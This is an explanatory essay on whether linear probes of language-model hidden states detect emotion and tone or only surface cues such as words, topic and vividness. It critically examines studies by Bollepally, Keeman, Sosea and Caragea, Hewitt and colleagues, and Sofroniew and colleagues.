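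Counting words works so well partly because some descriptions contain a word close in meaning to their label. One labelled furious reads "I was pissed when I saw someone put a dent in my car door", and one labelled grateful includes the word "thankful". Others name no emotion, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", which is labelled angry. Counting can still help with these, because broken windows are probably more common in angry descriptions than in grateful ones.

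Bollepally and colleagues also trained both kinds of classifier to separate each of the 45 possible pairs of emotions. They list seven of the results. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Hidden-state probe | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Sad and hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% |
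| Furious and grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Angry and lonely | 98.3% | 91.7% |
| Lonely and furious | 98.8% | 92.7% |

For furious and grateful, the probe made two errors per hundred descriptions, compared with about 12 for TF-IDF. For afraid and terrified, the probe was 1.1 points worse, a difference of fewer than ten descriptions that could easily be chance.

A gap like the one for furious and grateful shows that a linear rule on hidden states can use information that a linear rule on word counts can't. This could include word order, since hidden states can differ between "I was not scared" and "I was scared" in ways that reflect it. It might also include what the language model learned about rare words in its own training. If "livid" appears once in 3,200 training descriptions, TF-IDF provides almost no basis for giving it a weight, but the model may already represent it much like "furious",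 which would give the probe an advantage unrelated to recognising tone.

However, rare words are unlikely to explain all nine points, most of which seem to come from how the model combines words in context. A probe on the word vectors before the first layer did no better than TF-IDF, even though those vectors also come from the model's training and generally place related words close together.

The model may still be combining the words into a representation of the event. Damage to a car, a window or a fence involves different words, but in each case someone has harmed the writer's property. A probe that recognised this kind of event would do very well on furious against grateful but poorly on afraid against terrified, since the same mountain lion could make a writer feel either afraid or terrified. The results mostly fit this account. The exception is devastated against sad, which has a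 gap of almost nine points even though the emotions are similar, but the events behind them could also differ. The paper's examples are a mother's death for devastated and losing a job for sad.

The labels also describe what the writer felt in the situation, which may differ from the tone of the text. When Bollepally and colleagues compared 200 opening lines from the conversations with the average direction for each emotion, the labelled emotion ranked first for 50.5% of the lines. Some of these lines hardly reveal the label, such as "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday", which comes from a conversation labelled furious.

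They also tried to identify emotional words from hidden states, counting a token as emotional if its hidden state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the target emotion's direction. These tokens received 1.89 times as much attention as the rest of the user's message. The researchers argue that this definition avoids surface word cues because it uses the model's own geometry, but the direction comes from the labelled descriptions. If it mostly reflects emotion words, it will mostly select those words.

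### Politeness markers as a shortcut

A classifier using only word counts correctly labelled about 80% of the clearly polite and impolite Wikipedia requests in the dataset from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, so a politeness probe has to beat a strong baseline.

Counting words does fail on some polite phrases. Zhao and Hawkins used an experiment in which a speaker describes someone's performance with "was" or "wasn't" followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the performance was poor and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, people preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad".

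A linear classifier on single words gives each word a fixed weight. To rate "wasn't terrible" as more positive than "was terrible", it must give "wasn't" a higher weight than "was", but to rate "was amazing" as more positive than "wasn't amazing", it must do the reverse. No set of weights gets both comparisons right, so a probe that does must be using the combination of words. This test is still easy to pass, because a baseline that also counts pairs of neighbouring words would succeed.

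Such phrases are also rare. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and language models write their own comments, only 35 of 1,248 responses used negation in this way. Researchers who want to test a probe on these cases therefore have to collect or write them deliberately.

Using a language model to write the polite examples can make word cues an even stronger shortcut. Zhao and Hawkins found that models overuse hedging and indirectness, even where people would offer a compliment or show interest. A probe trained on such examples could easily learn to detect hedges and miss a warm, direct compliment such as "I love what you've done here."

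### When the words suggest the wrong answer

A harder test uses texts whose words suggest the wrong label. The 220 queries by Choo and colleagues are a good model, although they concern the kind of help a query calls for, not tone. In these queries, a phrase such as "Current Stock" wrongly suggests a need to look something up. Each query has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asks to change something in the world. The table shows how often a classifier got all three right. Guessing would do so 12.5% of the time.

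| Classifier | Ordinary test queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same with short character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over counts of words and word pairs grew from about 11 points on ordinary queries to about 22 on misleading ones. But its accuracy also fell from 94% to just over 60%, which suggests that it relied considerably on surface wording. Testing on the ordinary queries alone would not have shown this. E5, a neural network that turns each sentence into a vector, lost about as much accuracy as the word counts did, so using a trained language model does not by itself prevent such a drop.

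Part of the fall may have other causes, because the two sets contain different queries. GPT-5 wrote the misleading ones, and another language model screened them for naturalness and for a definite correct answer. A stricter test would present each query with and without the misleading phrase.

The result also varied greatly by label. The next table shows accuracy on the label that each misleading query targeted, where guessing gives 50%.

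| Label targeted by the misleading cue | Probe | Counts of words and word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Needs processing | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| Changes something in the world | 97.3% | 79.5% |

The last row is the weakest test of the three, although the cues seem to have barely affected the probe there. Word counts still got 79.5% right, so the cues can't have been very misleading. The labelling rule for this property also depends on explicit verbs, with "find a hotel" counted as looking and "book" as changing something, so a probe that detected those verbs would be following the definition. In the row for processing, word counts did worse than a coin toss, which confirms that the cues worked as intended, and the probe reached only 67.1%.

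For tone, the misleading cases would be courteous anger and good-humoured insults, the two mismatched cells of the crossed design. The word-only baseline should score below 50% on a good set of these cases. If it doesn't, the set is too easy to show much about the probe.

### Topic inside the direction

Wording is only one of the properties that can enter a probe's direction. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately added an imbalance in topic and measured how far it shifted the result. Their subject is steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states as it writes so that the text expresses more of some concept. They computed the direction for a concept $t$ as a difference between averages, much as one would for a simple probe:

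$$\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state of the texts for that concept and $\mu_G$ is the average over all concepts. The researchers took ten concepts from a steering benchmark, grouped the instructions into five topics, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

With the skewed set, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length (0.849²) lay along the topic direction. The steering score, which combines concept expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, also fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the known topic component raised the score to 0.583, so the topic was almost certainly the cause of the drop.

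In practice nobody knows the topic component in advance. Xenos and colleagues therefore propose a way of removing it without topic labels. For each concept $c$, a matrix $S_c$ records how widely its texts spread around the overall average in every direction. They then compute:

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}_t} S_c$$

The set $\mathcal{N}_t$ contains the other concepts, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise their spread. The method keeps the part of $\delta_t$ that lies along the directions in which $A_t$ is largest and discards the rest. In these directions, texts for the target concept spread more than other texts do. Under the topic skew, the remaining direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic, and the score was 0.543, or 88% of the method's score with balanced topics.

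This works for topic because texts for the other concepts also vary in topic. It would not remove insults that occurred only in angry texts, because angry texts would vary more along the insult direction than any others, and the formula would treat that direction as part of anger.

A study of images offers a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from features that tend to appear alongside its target, without identifying those features first. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, an image-recognition network. To test the horse probe, they collected false positives, which were images without horses that the probe had classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these from ordinary images without horses, and tested it on images of horses.

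The second kind of probe was trained without the target object, but averaged 74% accuracy over the 148 objects, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to occur in the same rooms. Visualisations showed that the probe for cars also responded to roads and vegetation.

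Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from features that predict the object but are not part of it. The 74% probably overstates this somewhat. The first probe selected the false positives, so they contain whatever it responds to, which may include real parts of the object, such as a cow's legs and body. Still, probes trained without examples of their target came within seven points of those trained with them.

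The same procedure can easily be applied to tone. A researcher would collect calm messages that the anger probe classifies as angry, train a second probe to separate them from other calm messages, and test it on angry messages. Reading the false positives would also help show what the anger probe depends on. If most of them are long complaints about refunds, it probably depends on length or topic.

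### Measuring what the hidden state adds to the words

Comparisons such as 63.6% against 54.6% subtract one accuracy from another. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out a flaw in this. If $B$ is the baseline, $\phi(X)$ is the hidden state for text $X$, and Perf is a probe's performance, the usual comparison is:

$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

Suppose a word counter classifies 80 of 100 messages correctly, and a hidden-state probe classifies 75 correctly, including 15 of the 20 that the word counter gets wrong. The hidden states then contain a great deal that the word counts lack. The difference of −5 still suggests that the hidden states add nothing, because they also lack some of what the word counts contain.

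Conditional probing gives both sources to the same probe. One probe receives the baseline joined to the hidden state, and another receives the baseline joined to a row of zeros:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The hidden state now only has to add what the baseline misses. In the example, a combined probe could get at most 95 messages right, which is 15 more than the baseline, whereas the probe on the hidden state alone got 5 fewer. Similarly, the result of 60.3% against 61.4% for afraid and terrified in EmpatheticDialogues doesn't show whether the probe and TF-IDF get the same descriptions right, so the hidden states might still add something that word counts miss.

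Hewitt and colleagues prefer to measure performance in bits. They define the uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$, once a probe from some family $\mathcal{V}$ has seen the baseline, as:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[B](Y)\right]$$

Here $f[B](Y)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, and the formula takes the best probe in the family. With logarithms to base 2, a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and one that gives it 0.9 leaves about 0.15. The contribution of the hidden state is the further reduction when the probe sees both:

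$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ matters because a model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can make the full text's information easier to use but can't add to it. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version but is useless to someone without the key. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the formula measures how much information the model's processing has made available to a linear rule.

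They tested the method on two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, with the word vectors before the first layer as the baseline. For parts of speech, ELMo's two later layers contributed 0.20 and 0.16 bits by simple subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 by conditional probing. Much of the apparent decline in the deeper layer was therefore a loss of information that the word vectors already contained. For sentiment, the two methods almost agreed, with 0.18 and 0.13 bits by subtraction and 0.17 and 0.13 by conditional probing. A balanced choice between positive and negative amounts to 1 bit, so context added a modest but useful amount of information beyond the average of the word vectors.

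Conditioning removes only what is in $B$. If the baseline is averaged word vectors, then word order, negation and the kind of event all count as additional information. A researcher who suspects that a tone probe relies on length or topic can add those to $B$, as speech researchers regress out acoustic features. If every angry message contains an insult and no calm one does, $B$ already predicts the label perfectly, and the gain is zero whether or not the hidden states represent anger. The method therefore works only if the words leave some doubt about the emotion, as they do in scenes that convey it without naming it.

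## Emotional scenes written without emotion words

One such scene describes a kitchen table laid for two. One plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photograph and a small urn sit across from a woman's seat. Most readers would recognise grief, although the text never mentions it. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used scenes like this to test whether probes can still detect emotion in keyword-free text, which conveys emotion through events and behaviour without naming it.

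Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 of these scenes, four for each combination of eight emotions and three topics. The emotions, taken from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's classification, are ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. The grief scenes, for example, are about bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. The rules exclude emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states. Keeman checked the scenes against lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and the great majority contained none of these words.

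The study also includes 96 neutral texts on the same topics and 80 keyword-rich texts from crowd-enVENT, a crowdsourced collection. The keyword-rich texts contain explicit phrases such as "I was devastated".

### Detecting emotion and telling emotions apart

Keeman ran the texts through three open models, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. Every prompt consisted of two worked examples, the text, and then "Answer:". The probes used the hidden state at the final colon. The worked examples contained emotion words, but leaving them out made almost no difference in the smallest instruct model. The table shows the AUROC at each model's best layer.

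| Model | Emotional or neutral, keyword-free | Which of eight emotions, keyword-rich | Which of eight emotions, keyword-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

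Probes separated the emotional scenes from the neutral texts almost perfectly by the third to sixth layer. They were 1% to 7% worse at telling the eight emotions apart when the scenes had no keywords.

The eight-way scores look better than they are. Keeman compares them with a chance level of 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy. The scores are AUROCs, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many emotions there are. Each emotion has 12 scenes and the others have 84 between them, so at 0.933 an average of about six scenes from other emotions score higher than each correct one, and at 0.989 about one does.

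Keeman also trained probes on keyword-rich texts and tested them on the scenes, where they reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94. If the probes had learned only words such as "devastated", they would have scored close to 0.5. This is the study's best evidence against keyword spotting, and it doesn't depend on the neutral texts. The two sets could still share words for events, since people who write about grief often mention funerals whether or not they say they were sad.

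In the opposite direction, probes trained on the scenes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on keyword-rich texts. Keeman takes the higher scores to mean that keyword-free texts give a purer emotion signal. A simpler explanation is that keyword-rich texts are easier to classify, because they describe an emotional event and also name the emotion.

Keeman infers two separate mechanisms from the pattern in the table: "affect reception", which detects that something emotional is happening, and "emotion categorization", which determines the emotion and relies partly on keywords. But a single, slightly noisy representation could also give a perfect score on separating emotional from neutral texts and a lower one on choosing among eight emotions, because the second task is harder. The keyword-rich and keyword-free sets also had different writers. In four of the six models, hidden states grouped more strongly by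 set than by emotion, which could reflect the keywords or the change of writer.

### Vivid description and topic

The emotional scenes are full of sensory detail, while the neutral texts read more like descriptions of procedures. A probe could therefore have learned to detect vivid writing instead of emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid texts with no emotional content, on subjects such as spectrometer calibration, a working canal lock and a tidal flat. These texts matched the emotional scenes in sentence structure and averaged 105 words, compared with 116 for the scenes.

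A probe on layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes. It classified none of the 24 as emotional, and the highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the probe had trained on the emotional scenes but not on the vivid texts. Even so, these results make it very unlikely that the probe was detecting vividness alone.

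However, Keeman excluded human stakes, relationships, moral weight, urgency and physical danger from the vivid texts, as well as emotion. A probe that detected whether something important was happening to a person would give a low score to a text about a spectrometer and a high score to one about a widow at breakfast. Separating emotion from importance would require a control text in which people face serious decisions that nobody is likely to feel much about.

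Topic is a particular concern for the eight-way probes. Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four-fifths of the texts, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every text has been tested. The folds had equal proportions of each emotion, but scenes on the same topic could be split between them. When a bereavement scene was in the test set, most of the other three bereavement scenes were probably in the training set, so a probe could correctly label the scene as grief by recognising bereavement. Training the probe on two of the grief topics and testing whether it identifies grief in the third would make this shortcut harder.

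Keeman tested whether scenes of the same emotion have similar hidden states across topics. For grief, for example, the test compares the average cosine similarity between grief scenes on different topics with their average similarity to scenes of other emotions. A permutation test then shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. None of the 48 tests (eight emotions in each of six models) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

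This doesn't show that the hidden states follow topic, because the tests had low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. The study's design controls for topic, but it included too few scenes. In simulations, the tests had 80% power to detect a gap of 0.009 in cosine similarity, but only about 20% to 40% for gaps between 0.001 and 0.005, where most of the study's gaps fell. Two grief results had uncorrected p-values of 0.006 and 0.004. Keeman treats them as a hint, which seems right, since 48 tests would produce an average of about 0.5 results below 0.01 by chance.

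### Copying hidden states between texts

Keeman used activation patching to test whether the models use the information that the probes find. In this method, a researcher runs a source text through the model and saves the hidden state of one token at one layer, then runs a target text, replaces the corresponding hidden state with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. If the model's answer changes, the replaced hidden state must affect it.

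Keeman patched the hidden state of the final colon and counted a patch as successful when the model's answer shifted towards the emotion of the source text. The table shows the best success rates for the three models whose rates the paper lists.

| Source and target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both keyword-rich | 75.0% to 87.5% |
| Both keyword-free | 44.6% to 62.5% |
| Keyword-rich into keyword-free, same emotion | 87.5% |
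| Keyword-rich into keyword-free, different emotion | 100% |

The samples for the last two rows are small, with eight same-emotion pairs and 17 different-emotion pairs. Keeman interprets the 100% as evidence that patching transfers a general signal that the content is emotional. In this interpretation, the signal helps the model correctly identify the target text's emotion, whatever emotion the source text had.

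This interpretation conflicts with the definition of success. If patching rage into a grief scene shifts the answer towards rage, the hidden state has transferred the specific emotion, which is the opposite of what Keeman concludes. The conclusion would make sense if success meant naming the target's emotion, grief. But then the result would have to be compared with the model's unpatched answers, because a patch with no effect would leave correct answers unchanged. A patch from a neutral text would also be a useful control, since it should provide no emotional boost.

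Another experiment gives clearer evidence that models depend on keywords when a text contains them. Keeman zeroed the output of one layer's attention, which combines information from different tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, doing this at layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5% on keyword-rich texts and by 91.7% on keyword-free ones. Keywords seem to give this small model an easier way to reach the answer, one that depends less on that layer's attention. In the 8B and 9B models, removing a single layer's attention rarely had a large effect on either kind of text.

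### A larger set with closer pairs

A month later, Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, released an enlarged collection of 480 texts. It includes the original scenes and their neutral counterparts.

| Part | Texts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 192 | Intense emotional scenes without emotion words |
| Neutral | 192 | One matched neutral text for each clinical scene |
| Moderate | 48 | Milder scenes on three of the topics |
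| Complex neutral | 48 | Vivid descriptions without human stakes |

The number of intense scenes doubles because there are now six topics: financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance and public witness. Keeman chose topics that could fit all eight emotions. A financial story, for instance, can end in theft and rage or in an unexpected rescue. This makes it easier to distinguish a response to money from a response to rage. However, each combination of emotion and topic still has only four scenes, and the earlier paper estimated that the topic test needed about twelve.

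The rules ban the name of the target emotion, close synonyms, related forms such as "furiously", and phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked each text against word lists and rewrote any that broke the rules.

One pair is about a college fund. In the clinical version, a father has thrown papers across the floor. His daughter's account is empty, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals over nine months, each just small enough to avoid a report. The week of the latest withdrawal, the brother sat at the father's table and advised him to save more for the girl. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

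In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on a table. The account has grown by 4%, and the brother co-signed it when it was opened. It has received six automatic deposits over nine months, the latest in a week when the two men met for dinner. The father picks up his phone to check the account online, then sets it aside and updates a spreadsheet. Unlike the other version, this one contains no theft, but both are about 80 words long and include the same people, the same papers and a phone.

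### What three automatic checks detected

Keeman ran three existing tools on the clinical scenes to check that they don't contain emotion keywords. VADER adds up positive and negative values for words on a list and applies a few rules. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links about 14,000 English words to emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The third tool is a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, trained to recognise emotions in Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset.

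Keeman compared the clinical and neutral texts with Mann–Whitney tests, which count how often a text from one group scores above a text from the other. Dividing each published count by the number of possible pairs (192 × 192 = 36,864) gives an AUROC for each tool.

| Tool | What it found in clinical scenes | AUROC, clinical against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | More negative sentiment | 0.69 |
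| NRC lexicon | A larger share of negative words | 0.61 |
| GoEmotions classifier | A higher probability of emotion | 0.73 |

VADER, which mostly adds up word scores, comes surprisingly close to the language model. It separates the clinical scenes from the neutral texts slightly better than it separates Keeman's keyword-rich comparison texts from the same neutral texts (0.63). One reason is that some keyword-rich texts are happy and so score higher.

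Keeman argues that VADER detects events rather than emotion vocabulary. None of 441 strongly positive or negative words in the keyword-free texts named an emotion. They included "wrong" (ten times) and "death" and "died" (eight times each). VADER also did badly at separating positive from negative emotions. Its median score was slightly positive for rage and grief, but clearly negative for amazement.

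This is good evidence that the emotion names are gone. But "death" is still a lexical cue if it occurs mainly in the emotional texts, and a probe could use it just as it could use "devastated".

Analysis with the NRC lexicon found even less. Words linked to emotions made up 6.0% of the clinical scenes, slightly less than the 7.1% in the neutral texts. Negative words made up 1.3% and 0.9%, respectively. Clinical scenes meant to convey different emotions did not differ significantly in six of the lexicon's eight emotion categories, and differed only weakly in the other two, anger and trust.

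The GoEmotions classifier assigned clinical scenes an average 0.44 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.29 for moderate scenes and 0.24 for neutral texts. It identified the correct emotion in only 10 of the 192 clinical scenes (5.2%), compared with 82.5% of keyword-rich texts. Keeman concludes that the classifier can detect from the situation that emotion is present, but not which emotion it is.

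The figure of 5.2% is below the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven labels, so missing information can't be the only cause. The classifier gave an average probability of 0.56 to the label "neutral", which is wrong for every clinical scene, and most of the rest to disgust. It had also trained on Reddit comments, which are very different from short third-person stories. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the situation is enough to identify the emotion, and the probes in the earlier study distinguished the emotions much better. Some scenes may also not convey the intended emotion clearly, which only human readers could settle.

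### Is keyword spotting falsified?

Keeman describes the keyword-spotting hypothesis as falsified. That conclusion is convincing if the hypothesis is that probes respond only to words that name emotions, because the scenes contain almost no such words and probes could still classify them, including probes trained on different texts.

More broadly, the probes may respond to any words that predict the label. In the college-fund pair, these could include "thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" in one text and "sorted", "automatic" and "spreadsheet" in the other. If Keeman often made neutral texts by turning a crisis into a routine, words about routine would recur in them. Neither paper reports a word-only baseline trained on the scenes. VADER reached 0.69 with fixed word values, and a trained classifier could well do better by fitting its weights to these texts. Detection peaked in early layers, but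 this doesn't help to rule out word cues, since Palit and colleagues traced a toxicity probe largely to first-layer features for insults and expletives.

Even a perfect score by a probe that ignored individual words wouldn't show that it had detected emotion. Unlike the two versions in a tone pair, these scenes differ in content, because one father has been robbed and the other hasn't. The difference between the model's hidden states for the two scenes therefore includes the theft, the broken trust and the lost savings as well as any representation of rage. A probe could separate the two classes by detecting high stakes or a departure from routine.

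Misfortune is a less complete explanation, because ecstasy, admiration and amazement are usually pleasant. It could still contribute, since the negative VADER scores for amazement suggest that some of those scenes are grim. Keeman also acknowledges that scenes of admiration and amazement tend to be more engaging than their neutral counterparts, so a probe may detect interest. In scenes of loathing, dehumanising phrases, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", may be associated with disgust even though they don't name it.

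A closer control could keep the theft's vocabulary but remove the betrayal. The account would still be empty after six withdrawals, but the father would have asked his brother to move the money to a better account. A high score for this version would suggest the probe was responding to withdrawals and an empty balance. A low score would be much stronger evidence that it was responding to what the events meant for the father.

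The probes also concern the emotion of a described situation rather than a speaker's tone. The scenes are third-person narratives, and nobody in the college-fund scene addresses the reader or directs anger at a listener. The narrator is about equally matter-of-fact in both versions. Keeman notes that models might process even first-person versions differently, and that testing them would require separate texts.

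In the first paper, Keeman calls it a genuine limitation that a single author wrote the scenes and no independent panel of readers assessed them, and gives four replies. The first is that the scenes passed the keyword check, but that check tests their vocabulary, not whether they convey the intended emotions. The second is that near-perfect detection confirms that the scenes are emotionally significant to the models. This is circular, because the result counts as detection of emotion only if the scenes are emotional. The third is that the scenes cover varied topics, which is a sensible precaution but led to an inconclusive test. The fourth is that the texts are public, so other researchers can check them.

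Neither paper reports human ratings, though the second describes a replication with several clinicians as planned and a priority. The website of Keido Labs, the research lab behind both papers, describes the collection as validated by the three automatic tools and doesn't mention readers. Psychologists usually expect more validation than this. Keeman, for example, cites an earlier set of emotion vignettes on which hit rates exceeded 80%.

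Human checks can be quite simple. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computes emotion vectors from generated stories. Its sole author read 300 stories in which the name of the intended emotion was not allowed, and judged that 298 clearly depicted that emotion. One of the two failures was a story about someone perplexed that came across as guilt, which a keyword check could not have caught. This is only a modest improvement on automatic checks, because a single reader gives no measure of agreement and this one had an interest in the result.

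### Rewording texts until a classifier fails

The clinical and neutral pairs keep the characters and objects but change the event. *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models* (2025) instead keeps the event and removes the words that make the emotion obvious. Sosea and Caragea started with test texts from GoEmotions and from CancerEmo, a collection of posts from an online health forum.

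They first trained BERT on each dataset. It correctly classified 1,745 of 3,067 test texts from GoEmotions and 1,603 of 2,254 from CancerEmo. Five students then rephrased the correctly classified texts, using fewer emotion words but preserving the meaning and the emotion. After each attempt, the student saw BERT's confidence in the original label. If BERT now predicted a different emotion, the student moved on. Otherwise the student tried again, up to four times.

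In a message of thanks, for example, replacing "thank you" with "shout out to you" reduced BERT's confidence in gratitude from 0.99 to 0.21. Another writer described his wife leaving him and his relapse after seven years clean, and BERT's confidence in sadness was 0.78. In his fourth attempt, he wrote that his wife did not want to be with him and that he had picked up his old habits. BERT's confidence in sadness fell to 0.23, and it predicted another emotion.

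Sosea and Caragea tested several models on the original texts and on the versions from each round of rephrasing. They also translated the originals into German and back, which changes some of the wording automatically. The table gives F1 scores for GoEmotions. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Original | Translated and back | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
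|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| OPT-IML, trained on GoEmotions | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

On CancerEmo, BERT's score similarly falls from 0.73 to 0.09, and ChatGPT's falls from 0.73 to 0.16. Sosea and Caragea conclude that models often rely on surface cues and lack an understanding of emotion.

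BERT's accuracy falls mostly because of how the test was built. Every round includes the texts that BERT originally got wrong, and later rounds keep each rephrasing that fooled it earlier. By the end of round 4, the students had failed to fool BERT on only 93 GoEmotions texts. It could therefore be right on at most 93 of 3,067 texts, or 3%, however well it handles implicit emotion in general.

The same filter can make the test unfairly hard for other models, because a rephrasing that loses the emotion is especially likely to pass. About 30% of the first rephrasings for GoEmotions changed BERT's answer. Suppose that 4 in every 100 rephrasings had lost the original emotion and all four changed BERT's answer. They would make up 4 of the 30 that passed, or 13%, so the filter would have more than tripled the proportion of bad examples. Sosea and Caragea had outside annotators check 175 examples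 from each dataset. Their agreement with the students was fairly high, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that figure is not the percentage of rephrasings that were valid.

Filtering against BERT also complicates comparisons between models. ChatGPT led by 0.12 in round 4 partly because the students had selected texts to defeat BERT, not ChatGPT. Filtering can't fully explain the low scores, though, because RoBERTa did almost as badly as BERT even though the students hadn't filtered against it. RoBERTa had trained on the same GoEmotions examples and had probably learned many of the same cues.

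Round 1 gives the fairest estimate of the effect of removing cues, since it includes every first attempt whether or not it fooled BERT. BERT's score fell by 0.10 and ChatGPT's by 0.08, compared with 0.04 for both after translation into German and back. Removing cues therefore seems to lower scores more than ordinary rewording does, but the difference is far smaller than it appears from the round 4 scores. Translation is also a rather weak paraphrase control because it leaves many emotion words in place.

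Sosea and Caragea found that the final rephrasings included 2.5 times as many texts without emotion cues as the originals, but also twice as many with misleading ones. One misleading text in their data, "amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline", expresses anger. A model that handles plainly worded implicit anger well could still fail on such a text because it misses the sarcasm.

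These scores come from the models' answers, so they don't show what a probe could find in the hidden states. A researcher could train a probe on the original GoEmotions texts and test it on all the first rephrasings, after independent readers had confirmed that each one still expressed the same emotion. Because the events stay the same, a large drop in the probe's performance would suggest that it relied on wording, an effect the college-fund pair can't isolate.

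## Emotion vectors tested by changing a single number

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. An emotion vector is a direction in hidden-state space computed from texts that express one emotion. The prompts in each comparison differ only in a number. For example, changing 1000 to 8000 in a message about a painkiller turns an ordinary dose into a dangerous one. No other test on written text controls wording as tightly; Keeman's matched clinical scenes differ from their neutral versions in dozens of words.

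### Computing the vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of the same 100 everyday topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This produced 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

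The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states over each story's tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\mu_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion $e$, the first version of its vector is:

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171}\mu_j$$

The subtraction removes what the stories for all emotions share, including their mix of topics and the general style of generated stories.

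The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to features unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers generated emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and found the main directions, $u_1$ to $u_K$, in which hidden states vary across them. They kept enough directions to account for 50% of the variance and removed them from every vector:

$$\tilde{v}_e = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_e \cdot u_k)\,u_k$$

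A text's score for an emotion is how far its hidden state lies along $\tilde{v}_e$, often expressed as a cosine. Most results come from a layer about two-thirds through the model. The removal step made scores less noisy from token to token, but the main findings also held without it.

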